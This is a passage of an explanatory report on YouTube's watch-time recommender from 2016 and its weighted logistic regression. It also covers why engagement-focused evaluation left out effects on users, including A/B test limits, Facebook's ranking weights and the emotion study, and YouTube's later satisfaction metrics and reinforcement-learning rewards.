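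The engineers also had to stop the system from underrating new videos. The training data covered several weeks, so a network trained on it in the ordinary way predicts a video's average popularity over that period, which puts recent uploads at a disadvantage. If the data covers 28 days and a video published two days ago has received 1% of all viewing on each day since, its average over the whole period is only 0.07%. The engineers therefore gave the network an extra input, the "example age", which is how long before the end of the training period each watch took place. The network can then learn that people watched this video only in the last two days. For live recommendations, the engineers set the input to zero so that the network predicts current viewing.

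The name of this input is misleading because, according to the online notes *Covington 2016*, it is the age of the training example, not of the video. All videos get the same value when the network makes recommendations, so new ones receive no bonus for being new. The network just stops underestimating them, and it can also detect when an older video's popularity has passed. According to Covington and colleagues, viewers prefer fresh videos as long as they are relevant, and adding the example age "dramatically" increased watch time on recent uploads in A/B tests. The paper gives no figure and doesn't report whether total watch time rose or viewing just moved from older videos to newer ones.

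### Ranking by expected watch time

The ranking network predicts how a particular viewer would respond to a particular impression, meaning one showing of a video. A person might be likely to watch a video in general but ignore it on the home page because of its thumbnail. Because the network scores only a few hundred videos, it can use hundreds of facts about each video and the viewer's past interactions with it. The most important ones describe what the viewer did with similar videos, such as how many videos they have watched from the same channel or how long ago they last watched something on the topic. A ranking that relies on such facts will tend to continue the viewer's existing habits. To reduce repetition, the network also uses a record of what the viewer was recently shown. If they didn't watch a video, its score is lower the next time the page loads.

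To turn all this into expected watch time, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Logistic regression works with odds, which are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. If 50 out of 1,000 impressions lead to a click, the odds of a click are 50 ÷ 950, or about 0.05. In YouTube's version, each clicked impression counts as many times as the number of seconds the person watched, while each unclicked impression counts once. Let *N* be the number of impressions, *k* the number of clicks and Σ*T* the total watch time from those clicks. The model then learns these odds:

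odds = Σ*T* ÷ (*N* − *k*)

Expected watch time per impression, E[*T*], is Σ*T* ÷ *N*, and the click-through rate, *P*, is *k* ÷ *N*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *N* gives:

odds = E[*T*] ÷ (1 − *P*)

When few impressions lead to clicks, 1 − *P* is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time, E[*T*]. If the 50 clicks each lead to 200 seconds of viewing, the total is 10,000 seconds, and E[*T*] over the 1,000 impressions is 10 seconds. The odds are 10,000 ÷ 950 = 10.53, about 5% higher than E[*T*].

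This calculation treats all impressions alike, but the network has to make a separate prediction for each viewer and video. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the case of one viewer and one video. The model learns the odds of a click multiplied by the watch time that would follow, which is again close to expected watch time if a click is unlikely. Logistic regression produces the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube applies the exponential function to recover the odds and uses them to score videos. An ordinary logistic regression model would convert them into a probability.

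The three invented videos at the start of this report, with expected watch times of 4, 48 and 24 seconds, would have odds of 5.0, 52.2 and 25.3. Ranking them by odds gives the same order as ranking them by expected watch time. The actual ranking could differ, because the engineers kept adjusting the final objective.

### When clicks are common

The approximation gets worse as clicks become more frequent, and it can put two videos in the wrong order:

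| | Video with few clicks | Video with many clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 500 |
| Time watched after each click | 200 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Total watch time | 10,000 seconds | 9,500 seconds |
| Expected watch time per impression | 10 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Odds learned by the model | 10.53 | 19 |

The video with many clicks brings slightly less viewing, but the model gives it nearly twice the score, because only 500 unclicked impressions remain in the denominator. Simulations in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* show the same effect. The estimate was almost identical to the true average watch time at a click-through rate of 0.1%, but at a rate of 50% it was 12.6 instead of 6.3.

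The error always favours videos that people click on often, even though the system was meant to stop rewarding clicks for their own sake. At YouTube's usual click-through rates, the effect is small. Covington and colleagues state that the rate is low but give no figure. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts it at around 1%, which would make the odds only 1% too high. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos have rates between 2% and 10%. At 2% the odds are 2% too high, and at 10% they are 11% too high. A video with a 10% rate could therefore rank above one with a 2% rate whose expected watch time is up to 9% longer. These rates are averages over many viewers, and a fan of a channel may be much more likely to click on its new upload. If the chance of a click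 is 30%, the odds are 43% too high.

The engineers could have avoided the error by also counting every clicked impression once as a negative example. The denominator would then be *N*, and the odds would equal expected watch time exactly.

On TikTok, YouTube Shorts and similar feeds, videos play automatically in full screen, so there is no click to predict. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) still calls predicting watch time critical to these services, and describes click-through rate as a misleading proxy for satisfaction there. Zhan and colleagues adapted the 2016 method for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 320 million daily users. Instead of clicks, they counted a viewing as a positive example if it lasted longer than 60% of all viewings on the app. Positive examples then make up 40% of the total, which would make the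 odds two-thirds too high as an estimate of watch time, so they also trained the model to predict this share and used the prediction to correct the result.

The adapted YouTube method missed the true watch time by 66 seconds on average, against 28 seconds for a simpler method that predicts the number of seconds directly. But it was slightly better at predicting which of two viewings would be longer, getting 69.4% of pairs right against 68.4%. For ranking, getting the order right matters more than predicting the exact time. In a one-day live test, the adapted method increased total watch time by 0.18%.

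### Long videos

Predicted watch time depends partly on the length of the video, even when the prediction is accurate. Google's *Scoring*, another page of its course for developers, warns that a system that ranks by watch time may recommend very long videos and give people a poor experience, even though several short viewings can be just as good as one long one.

Zhan and colleagues found that impressions at Kuaishou shifted progressively towards longer videos over 11 months in which the app aimed to increase watch time. They attribute the shift to this objective and the feedback loop. Their data doesn't rule out other causes, such as a change in what people uploaded, because there was no comparison group without the watch-time objective. But the mechanism they identify in the 2016 method is plausible. Longer videos tend to collect more seconds of watch time and so get more weight in training,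 and a model trained this way will predict less well for short videos.

Their remedy was to divide videos into 30 groups by length and predict how a viewing would compare with others in the same group. Someone who watches 50 seconds of a one-minute video might rank near the top of its group, while 50 seconds of a half-hour video would rank near the bottom. The system then converted the predicted position back into seconds and ranked videos by that number. In the live test, this produced 0.75% more watch time than predicting seconds directly, when a typical improvement at Kuaishou was about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly. So part of the preference for long videos was a prediction error that reduced viewing time. However accurate the predictions are, a long video still has an advantage when people watch it for more seconds, because the system ranks by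 seconds watched.

### What made the predictions better

Covington and colleagues tested both networks on viewing data they had held back from training. They scored candidate generation by mean average precision, which is higher when the videos people went on to watch appear near the top of the predicted list. A network without any inner layers did about as well as the older matrix factorization system. Adding and widening layers improved the score until the gains became small and training became difficult. The largest version had four inner layers, which produced 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 numbers in turn.

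Extra information about the user also helped. According to the notes in *Covington 2016*, the approximate scores on the paper's chart were 6% with the watch history alone, 9% with searches added, 10% with the example age and 11% with everything. The scores are low because the network has to find the right video among a million. The large gain from searches suggests that they add a good deal of information that isn't in the watch history.

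To evaluate ranking, the engineers devised a measure that weights each mistake by watch time. They took pairs of videos that a user had seen on the same page, one clicked and one not. If the network scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the time the user had spent watching the clicked video as "mispredicted". The loss is mispredicted watch time as a share of total watch time. Suppose people watched the clicked videos in three pairs for 600, 300 and 100 seconds. A network that gets only the last pair wrong has a loss of 10%, while one that gets only the first pair wrong has a loss of 60%.

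Wider networks and deeper networks both had lower losses on data from the following day. The engineers settled on three inner layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 numbers, which gave the best results within their limit on computing time. For quantities such as the time since a person last watched a channel, they also gave the network the square and the square root, so that it could learn curved relationships more easily. Leaving out the squares and square roots raised the loss by 0.2%.

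Changing the objective had a much bigger effect. When the engineers gave clicked and unclicked impressions the same weight, so that the network predicted clicks instead of watch time, the loss rose by 4.1%. This is the paper's only direct comparison of the two objectives, and Covington and colleagues call the result unsurprising. The loss is based on watch time, so a model trained on watch time should do better on it than one trained on clicks. The model trained on clicks might well have done better on a test based on clicks. The result confirms that the weighting worked as intended, but it doesn't show whether viewers liked the videos more.

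A video's position on the page also makes the pairs weaker evidence of what people want. *Scoring* explains that items further down the screen get fewer clicks, and advises developers to score every video as if it were at the top. Covington and colleagues describe no correction for position. The test also covers only videos that YouTube chose to show, so it can't detect that a viewer would have preferred something else.

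### The surrogate problem

Covington and colleagues acknowledge a gap between what they predicted and what they wanted. They rarely learn whether a viewer was satisfied, and they say that recommendation often means solving a "surrogate problem" and applying the answer somewhere else. Their example is the assumption behind the Netflix Prize, that accurate predictions of ratings lead to good film recommendations. YouTube's surrogate for candidate generation was to predict the next watch. They found that the choice of surrogate had an outsized effect on live results but was very hard to assess with offline tests, and they call choosing one more art than science.

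Improving a model's performance on the surrogate task can even make it a worse recommender. If a person has just searched for Taylor Swift, the video they watch next will probably be one of the search results, so a network with access to that search can predict the next watch well by repeating those results. But the engineers found that a home page that repeats someone's last search performs very poorly. They therefore gave the network the words of past searches as an unordered collection, which removed the information about which search came immediately before the watch. This probably made the network less accurate at predicting the next watch, but its recommendations improved.

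This is why the engineers used offline tests only to guide development. These tests measured precision (the share of recommended videos that people watched), recall (the share of watched videos that the system had recommended) and ranking loss. The engineers relied on A/B tests for the final judgement on a model because the results did not always agree with the offline ones. The A/B tests measured click-through rate, watch time and "many other metrics that measure user engagement", which the paper doesn't list.

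An A/B test of this kind can expose a bad surrogate if people click and watch less in response, as they did when the home page repeated their searches. But if a change leads people to watch more of something they later regret, the test records an improvement. Covington and colleagues mention YouTube's viewer surveys only as feedback too scarce to train on, and they report no survey results for either network.

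## Why effects on users were left out of evaluation

Covington and colleagues judged their 2016 system by clicks, watch time and other engagement measures. They did not report whether viewers regretted what they had watched, whether their viewing grew broader or narrower, how they felt or what they came to believe. They also did not report how any of these changed over months of recommendations. YouTube may have studied some of this privately, since companies don't publish everything they test. But most published work on recommenders had the same gaps, and there are at least six possible reasons for them.

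The remedy depends on why the effects were left out. Better experiments help when nobody knows how to detect an effect. They do little when a company could measure the effect but has no interest in doing so, or when it has already measured a harm and left the system as it is.

### Stored records hold tastes fixed

Offline evaluation, as in the Netflix Prize, tests a model on records of past behaviour, which the model can't change. A test on a viewer's choices in March, for example, can't detect that an algorithm would have bored her with cookery videos by September. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) point out in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* that past recommendations influence both the data a system collects and the preferences of its users. A stored data set leaves out the influence on preferences.

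The records are also a biased test of any new system, as Resnick and colleagues noticed in 1994. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, a later paper on YouTube, describes the same bias in the company's logs.

More complete records would solve only part of the problem. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes the faults of real offline tests, which use sparse and biased data, from the limits of an ideal test with perfect data, which might still miss feedback loops, the influence of the interface and long-term satisfaction.

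A company could still use its logs to track how users change, for example by counting how many subjects or channels each person watches every month and following the figure for years. It couldn't tell from the logs alone whether recommendations had caused a change, but an experiment could help with that, and YouTube's engineers already relied on A/B tests for their final decisions. The limits of stored data therefore explain much of why academic research left out effects on users, but not much of why YouTube did.

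### What an A/B test cancels out

Most A/B tests are too short to detect slow effects, such as the drop in activity that Facebook saw only after two years of showing people more clickbait. They also compare two groups of users on the same platform, so they miss anything that changes both groups equally.

Video makers can cause a change of this kind. Many lengthened their videos after YouTube began to favour watch time. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, the comedian Cody Ko said his videos had gone from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. A manager at the video network Whistle Sports said his company was trying to generate watch time because YouTube favours it. Makers upload one version of each video, so viewers in both groups of a test get the same one.

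Suppose, with invented figures, that YouTube tests watch-time ranking against click ranking and asks viewers how much of their viewing they regret:

| Share of viewing that people regret | Before makers lengthen their videos | After makers lengthen their videos |
|---|---|---|
| Click ranking | 10% | 14% |
| Watch-time ranking | 11% | 15% |

A test before the launch compares 11% with 10% and finds an increase of one percentage point. If YouTube kept a small group of users on click ranking for a year after the launch, it would compare 15% with 14% and again find an increase of one point. The full effect of the switch, including how video makers respond to it, is five points, from 10% to 15%. The later comparison misses four of those points because the makers' response raises the figure equally in both groups.

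Real cases are harder to interpret, because advertising also rewarded longer videos. Ko lengthened his videos after YouTube had removed advertisements from some of them. He also found that viewers kept watching the longer ones, and he thought this was because he had time for more jokes. Some viewers may therefore have liked the change.

Companies find it harder to measure effects on people who make content than on people who view it. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues at LinkedIn explain that this is because a producer's experience depends on which version of the system their audience has. If half of a producer's viewers are in the treatment group and half are in the control group, the producer isn't clearly in either.

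The two groups can also influence each other through the data they generate. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a recommender with millions of users, in which whole countries were assigned to a version that recommended more new material. Viewers in countries that kept the old version also began to consume more new material, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. This was probably because both versions learned from the same data. Viewers in the treated countries would have revealed which new items were appealing, and the old version would then have recommended those items elsewhere. A simple comparison of the two groups would have understated the change's effect on what people consumed. Brennan and colleagues caution that their before-and-after comparison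 doesn't rigorously prove this mechanism.

Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win a test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this in a mathematical model where algorithms must divide their recommendations between options that have done well so far and options with little data. For example, a cautious algorithm might always show the current favourite, while an exploring one uses a tenth of its recommendations to try alternatives. On its own, the cautious algorithm may get stuck on a video that people watch for five minutes when they would watch another for six. In a test with shared data, the exploring algorithm finds the better video and the cautious one then shows it too, averaging six minutes. If the trial videos average four minutes, the exploring algorithm averages only 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 and loses the test. But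 once the company gives everyone the cautious algorithm, there is no longer an exploring algorithm to find the next good video.

This error matters for the range of what people watch, because it favours the algorithm that tries fewer things. In the model, it arises when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much. Li and colleagues suggest gradually moving more users to the apparent winner and watching the average for the whole platform. If that average falls as the winner's share of users grows, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

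Companies had ways round some of these problems when the YouTube paper came out. Instagram began to rank its feed in 2016, and @Scale's *measurement and analysis of predictive feed ranking models on instagram*, a talk about that launch, covers tests on whole countries, tests on separate parts of the social network and experiments on people who post. Tests on whole countries give imprecise estimates because there are few countries to compare. People in different countries also watch some of the same things. Training each version only on its own group's data keeps the groups apart, but it gives both versions less to learn from, and this may harm one more than the other. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, all the alternative designs were less biased than the ordinary one, although none was best in every respect. A large company could therefore have roughly estimated the effects that reach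 everyone, though they were hard to measure.

### A slow effect that Google measured

Slow effects on individual users were easier to study, as Google had shown with its advertising. People who see too many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, a change known as ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's search advertising group measured it.

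Running an ordinary A/B test for longer isn't enough to measure changes in users' habits. If one group gets more advertisements for three months, its clicks will differ from the other group's both because it has more to click on and because its habits have changed. The direct effect of the extra advertisements is usually much larger and varies with the seasons and with other updates to the site, so it obscures the change in habits.

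Google solved this by following the test with a period in which both groups got the same advertisements. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned earlier. This method gives no results until the test is over, so the team added another comparison. Every day it drew a fresh sample of users who normally saw the standard version and gave them the new version for that day only. Suppose that users who have had the new version for two months click on an advertisement in 9 out of 100 searches, while users who have it just for today click in 10. Both groups see the same version, so long exposure has made people about 10% less willing to click.

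The team plotted how people's willingness to click changed over time after each of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case it moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. A typical study took about three months, and Google ran few of them because they were expensive. The team used the results to build a model that predicted long-term responses from the quality of the advertisements, so it could judge later changes without waiting three months. Short tests might have supported showing more advertisements, but Hohnhold and colleagues report that Google cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which was good for both users and the business.

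Google owned YouTube throughout, and could have used the same design to test whether six months of a new ranking changed what people chose to watch. Hohnhold and colleagues thought that much of their method would work outside advertising, for instance to study how often people visit a site. A recommender complicates the test because it responds to each person's history. Even if both groups used identical software after the test, they would still get different videos, so the researchers would need to offer everyone the same selection for a while. This would have been awkward, but a company that was already running live tests constantly could have done it.

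Ads blindness affected revenue directly, and Google could observe it in clicks. The range of what people watch can also be observed in the logs, but it doesn't affect revenue directly. If YouTube never studied how its ranking changed that range over time, it was probably because nobody needed the answer. Regret, mood and belief are harder to study because they leave no such trace in the logs.

### Opinions that no log records

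Viewers' opinions were scarce, which was a good reason for Covington and colleagues to train their networks on viewing. It is a much weaker reason for leaving satisfaction out of the evaluation, because a company comparing two versions of a recommender only needs the average survey answer from the users of each version.

If detecting a small shift in well-being takes about 6,000 answers per group, and only 1% of people reply, the company has to invite about 600,000 people per group. YouTube had more than a billion users in 2016, so each group would have been about 0.06% of them. Viewers would only have to say how they felt, not how YouTube had affected them, because the company could estimate the effect by comparing the answers of randomly assigned groups.

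Surveys of this kind have faults that a larger sample doesn't fix. People who reply may differ from those who don't, and if a new ranking drives dissatisfied users away, average satisfaction will rise among those left to survey. Effects on beliefs are even harder to measure, because the company has to decide which beliefs to ask about. A change in ranking might alter one viewer's opinion of vaccines and another's opinion of a football manager, and a questionnaire on politics would miss both. The claim that nobody could measure the effects is therefore partly true for beliefs, but YouTube could have made at least a rough comparison of satisfaction, regret and well-being, and the 2016 paper contains no such comparison.

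### Goals and pay

Companies may have had little wish to measure effects on users. At YouTube, where watch time influenced even staff pay, an engineer who found that a popular change made people unhappier would have been arguing against the company's target. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, described a similar culture there to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021, saying that "the metrics make the decision".

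But Google didn't always put its targets first. YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015 even though watch time fell in the first weeks, and Google's advertising team recommended showing fewer advertisements. Both changes turned out to serve the company's long-term interests, which made them easier to defend. Pay also doesn't explain why university researchers, who earned nothing from YouTube's watch time, left out the same effects.

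### The habits of researchers

Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, blame academics for relying on whatever is easy to count. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary said to have done the same during the Vietnam War. Of the 117 papers on recommenders they found from two large artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92% used only offline experiments. Even at the specialist conference where YouTube had presented its system, almost three in four papers did.

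Most of the colleagues Jannach and Bauer asked knew the limits of offline tests. They said that they would need a real system to do better, or that "user studies are difficult". Researchers also had a career incentive to use standard offline tests, because reviewers seldom question them, whereas researchers who design a new kind of study have to defend it. Jannach and Bauer add that most measures capture only benefits, such as accurate predictions, and that very few researchers try to quantify harm.

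More recent surveys describe much the same situation. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) cites a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022 in which the vast majority of papers used only a few metrics and relied heavily on offline experiments. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) covers methods for making recommendations reflect the full range of a person's interests, so that someone who mostly likes thrillers but sometimes enjoys comedies gets some of each. Few researchers in this area asked people whether they preferred the result: 88% of the studies were offline, 8% included a user study, and only one paper reported a live experiment. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (September 2026) still calls offline evaluation the dominant approach. It defends the approach on the fair grounds that user studies tend to be small and short, and that people may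 behave differently in a laboratory.

The pattern extends beyond recommenders to machine-learning research more generally. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise to new data in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 68% didn't mention such a need. Only two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it.

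These figures describe what influential researchers chose to write about, which isn't quite the same as what they cared about. Many of the papers concern general methods with no particular use, so a paragraph on harm would have been guesswork. That reason doesn't apply to a recommender that already serves a billion people. The sample also ends before 2020, when one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, began to ask authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. Still, an engineer who followed the conventions of the time could publish a paper on YouTube's ranking without discussing its effects on viewers, and reviewers would not have considered this an omission.

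Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods. Company involvement could have made researchers less willing to look for harm, though the study doesn't test that. It could equally have helped them study effects on users, because companies had the users and data that academics lacked.

### Data that outsiders couldn't get

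Nobody outside YouTube could assign its viewers to different rankings or see what it had recommended to them. Academics who wanted to study effects on users had to work with volunteers and automated accounts, or build their own service, which only a few could do. University researchers ran MovieLens, so Cosley and colleagues could alter its predicted ratings. But researchers can't learn much about the effects of an evening on YouTube from a film site with an academic audience.

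Companies could do such research and publish it, but Facebook discovered the risks of doing so in June 2014. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, they had changed the feeds of 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, others saw fewer containing negative words, and control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The reverse happened among people who saw fewer negative posts.

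The effect was tiny. Kramer put it at about one fewer emotional word per thousand over the week. Counting words is also a crude way to measure emotion, since people may copy their friends' tone without feeling any different. The public was angry mainly about consent, because Facebook hadn't asked the users and the paper relied on their acceptance of Facebook's general data policy. The journal published an expression of concern about whether the study had fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook apologised for how it had handled the matter and in October 2014 announced stricter internal review of research.

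Critics of the outcry worried that it would teach companies not to measure or publish such effects. Facebook changes its ranking all the time, and each change may affect people's moods, but the company was criticised for the one whose effects it measured and published. This probably made other companies more cautious, although nobody knows how many studies they dropped or kept private. But the episode can't be the main explanation, because researchers had already neglected effects on users for two decades before 2014. Fear of bad publicity also gives companies a reason to keep results private but not to stop collecting them, and Facebook continued to collect them.

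### Side effects that Facebook's staff documented

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and watching. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that such interactions are better for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook therefore did consider its users' welfare when it chose this objective. It also had a commercial reason, because people had been commenting and posting less.

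In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described the formula from internal documents that Haugen had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. A substantial comment could therefore outweigh 29 likes, whether it was friendly or abusive.

Facebook's own researchers wrote that misinformation, hostile content and violence were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the new weights had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards attacking their opponents because such posts now spread further. Ordinary A/B tests don't show this kind of response by publishers, because it affects both test groups. Facebook learned of it by talking to the parties.

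Staff proposed several remedies, including removing the extra weight given to posts that were predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore limiting its response to evidence about users' welfare in order to protect a measure that was supposed to represent that welfare.

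The company replied that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing in some countries for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any formula, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. Both points are reasonable. The leaked documents are also a selection, and they don't include an experiment showing how much angrier the new weights made the feed.

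The anger emoji is a clearer example. From 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction as worth five likes, including the angry face, and some employees warned early on that this would favour divisive posts. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post*, which reported this in October 2021 from the same set of documents, wrote that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active on Facebook as before.

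## YouTube's turn to satisfaction and long-term reward, 2016 to 2026

YouTube began to change what it optimised in 2016, the year Covington and colleagues presented their watch-time system. A spokeswoman later told Bergen and Shaw that the company altered its recommendation algorithm that year to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Over the next ten years, YouTube's engineers added predictions of these responses to the ranking, then began to train the system on the results of whole sequences of recommendations. The company also started demoting some videos it considers harmful, even if viewers enjoy them.

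### Valued watch time

YouTube measures valued watch time, the time people spend watching videos they rate four or five stars, by surveying some viewers about a video they have watched. It also asks them to explain high and low ratings. Few viewings have a survey response, so engineers trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube says it tests the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

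YouTube hasn't published a formula for combining these predictions with viewing time. The simplest method is to multiply them, which would leave long videos with much of their advantage. Forty minutes of viewing with a 60% chance of a high rating would count as 24 valued minutes, while a ten-minute tutorial with a 95% chance would count as 9.5.

Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two other internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention. YouTube had not yet settled how to calculate quality watch time, but both metrics already influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers. It is unclear whether quality watch time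 is the same as valued watch time. The company declined to comment on the new metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

### Predicting engagement and satisfaction separately

The 2016 ranking network estimated only watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for YouTube's "Up next" panel that makes several predictions about each video. Some are about engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and others are about satisfaction, such as whether the viewer will like the video, dismiss it or rate it highly. The system multiplies the predictions together to get a score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand.

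The weights can decide which video ranks higher. Suppose the system predicts that a viewer will watch video A for ten minutes, with a 4% chance of a like, and video B for eight minutes, with a 6% chance. Multiplying the two predictions with equal weight puts B ahead, 0.48 to 0.40. One common way to give likes less weight is to take the square root of their probability, which puts A ahead, 2.00 to 1.96. Knowing that the formula includes satisfaction therefore isn't enough to tell how much it counts, and Zhao and colleagues don't publish the weights.

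When one network predicts such different responses using the same inner layers, improving one prediction can make another worse. Zhao and colleagues divided part of the network into "experts", small groups of layers that all the predictions use, but in different proportions. With eight experts, people spent 0.45% more time watching recommended videos and the survey-based satisfaction metric rose by 3.07%, compared with a smaller ordinary network. An ordinary network that needed as much computing as the one with experts gained 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the gain in satisfaction came from size alone. The test supports the new design, but because all these networks predicted both kinds of response, it doesn't show what viewers gained when YouTube stopped ranking by watch time alone.

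The new system also corrected for each video's position in the list, which the 2016 paper had not mentioned. People click more on videos near the top, so a network trained on clicks partly learns where the old system put each video. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that took only position and device type as input. During training, they added its output to the main network's prediction on the log-odds scale. They left the position out when the system recommended videos.

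For example, if the top place doubles the odds of a click for any video, a video that 10% of people click in that place has odds of 1 to 9. Without the boost, its odds would be 1 to 18, or a chance of about 5%. The main network then only has to predict that 5%. In a live test, the correction raised engagement by 0.24%, whereas giving the main network the position as an input lowered it by 0.07%. Zhao and colleagues report no satisfaction figure for this test.

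### Rewarding a sequence of recommendations

Each of these predictions concerns a single impression, but a recommendation can also affect what the viewer does afterwards. Reinforcement learning is a method of training software to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. For a recommender, the action is showing a video, and the reward is a number that engineers calculate from the viewer's response. The policy is the rule that gives each video its probability of being shown. Training tries to maximise the total reward:

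total reward = *r₀* + γ*r₁* + γ²*r₂* + …

Here *r₀* is the reward from the present recommendation, *r₁* the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a video that earns 10 points and ends the session has a total of 10. A video that earns 4 points and leads to two more that earn 5 and 6 has a total of 4 + 4.5 + 4.86 = 13.36, so the system would recommend it instead. Counting later rewards also gives the system an incentive, at least in theory, to change what viewers want.

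In 2019, Minmin Chen, Paul Covington and other Google engineers published a method for doing this on a very large catalogue. They used the REINFORCE algorithm, which makes a recommendation more likely in similar circumstances if a high total reward followed it. The policy is a softmax, like the candidate network of 2016, but its probabilities describe how often the system should recommend each video rather than how likely the person is to watch it next.

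REINFORCE assumes that the system learns from its own recommendations, while YouTube's records come from earlier versions. The engineers corrected for this by weighting each example:

weight = probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy

If the old system showed a video 1% of the time and the new one would show it 3% of the time, each record of it counts three times. An exact correction for a sequence multiplies the ratios for all its steps, so a sequence of three such steps would count 27 times. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same method and describes this multiplication.

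*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates learning with and without the weights. Ten items are worth from 1 to 10 points, and the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the weights, the learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it, so the two middle items each get about 14% of recommendations and the best item gets less than 5%. A learner that uses the weights finds the best item.

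The corrected policy puts nearly all its probability on one video, which is another problem because a page has room for several. In a second simulation, two items are worth 10 and 9 points and the rest 1 point each. A further correction for showing two items at a time splits the probability roughly 60 to 40 between the best two. The 2019 paper is named after this "top-K" correction, where K is the number of items shown.

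SlateQ, another method from 2019, chooses a whole page of videos, or slate. There are more than a million billion billion ways to fill ten places in order from 300 candidates, far too many to evaluate one by one. SlateQ assumes that what happens next depends only on the video the viewer picks. It can therefore value a page by multiplying each video's chance of being picked by the reward that would follow, then adding the results. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) says that SlateQ ignored the effect of a video's position on its chance of a click.

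### Putting satisfaction into the reward

Reinforcement learning maximises whatever reward the engineers define, so if the reward is minutes watched, it just maximises minutes over a longer period. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested a reward that also took account of survey answers. They worked at Google and did not name the platform, but Wu and colleagues later cited their paper to explain YouTube's satisfaction metric.

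The researchers first compared more than two million survey ratings with how much of each item people had finished. People tended to finish more of the items they rated highly. But people who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently, and the time someone spent on an item predicted their rating less well than which item it was. These results support using surveys, since they show that viewing time leaves out much of what people say about a video.

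Viewers answered only about 2% of survey requests, so the researchers trained a second network, alongside the policy, to predict whether a viewer would give four or five stars. Multiplying the engagement reward by this probability reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. It worked better to also set the reward to zero whenever the probability was 75% or less. For example, if engagement is measured in minutes, a 40-minute viewing with a 70% chance of a high rating gets no reward, while a ten-minute viewing with a 90% chance gets a reward of nine.

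The live test ran for more than a month, with a control group whose reward was engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
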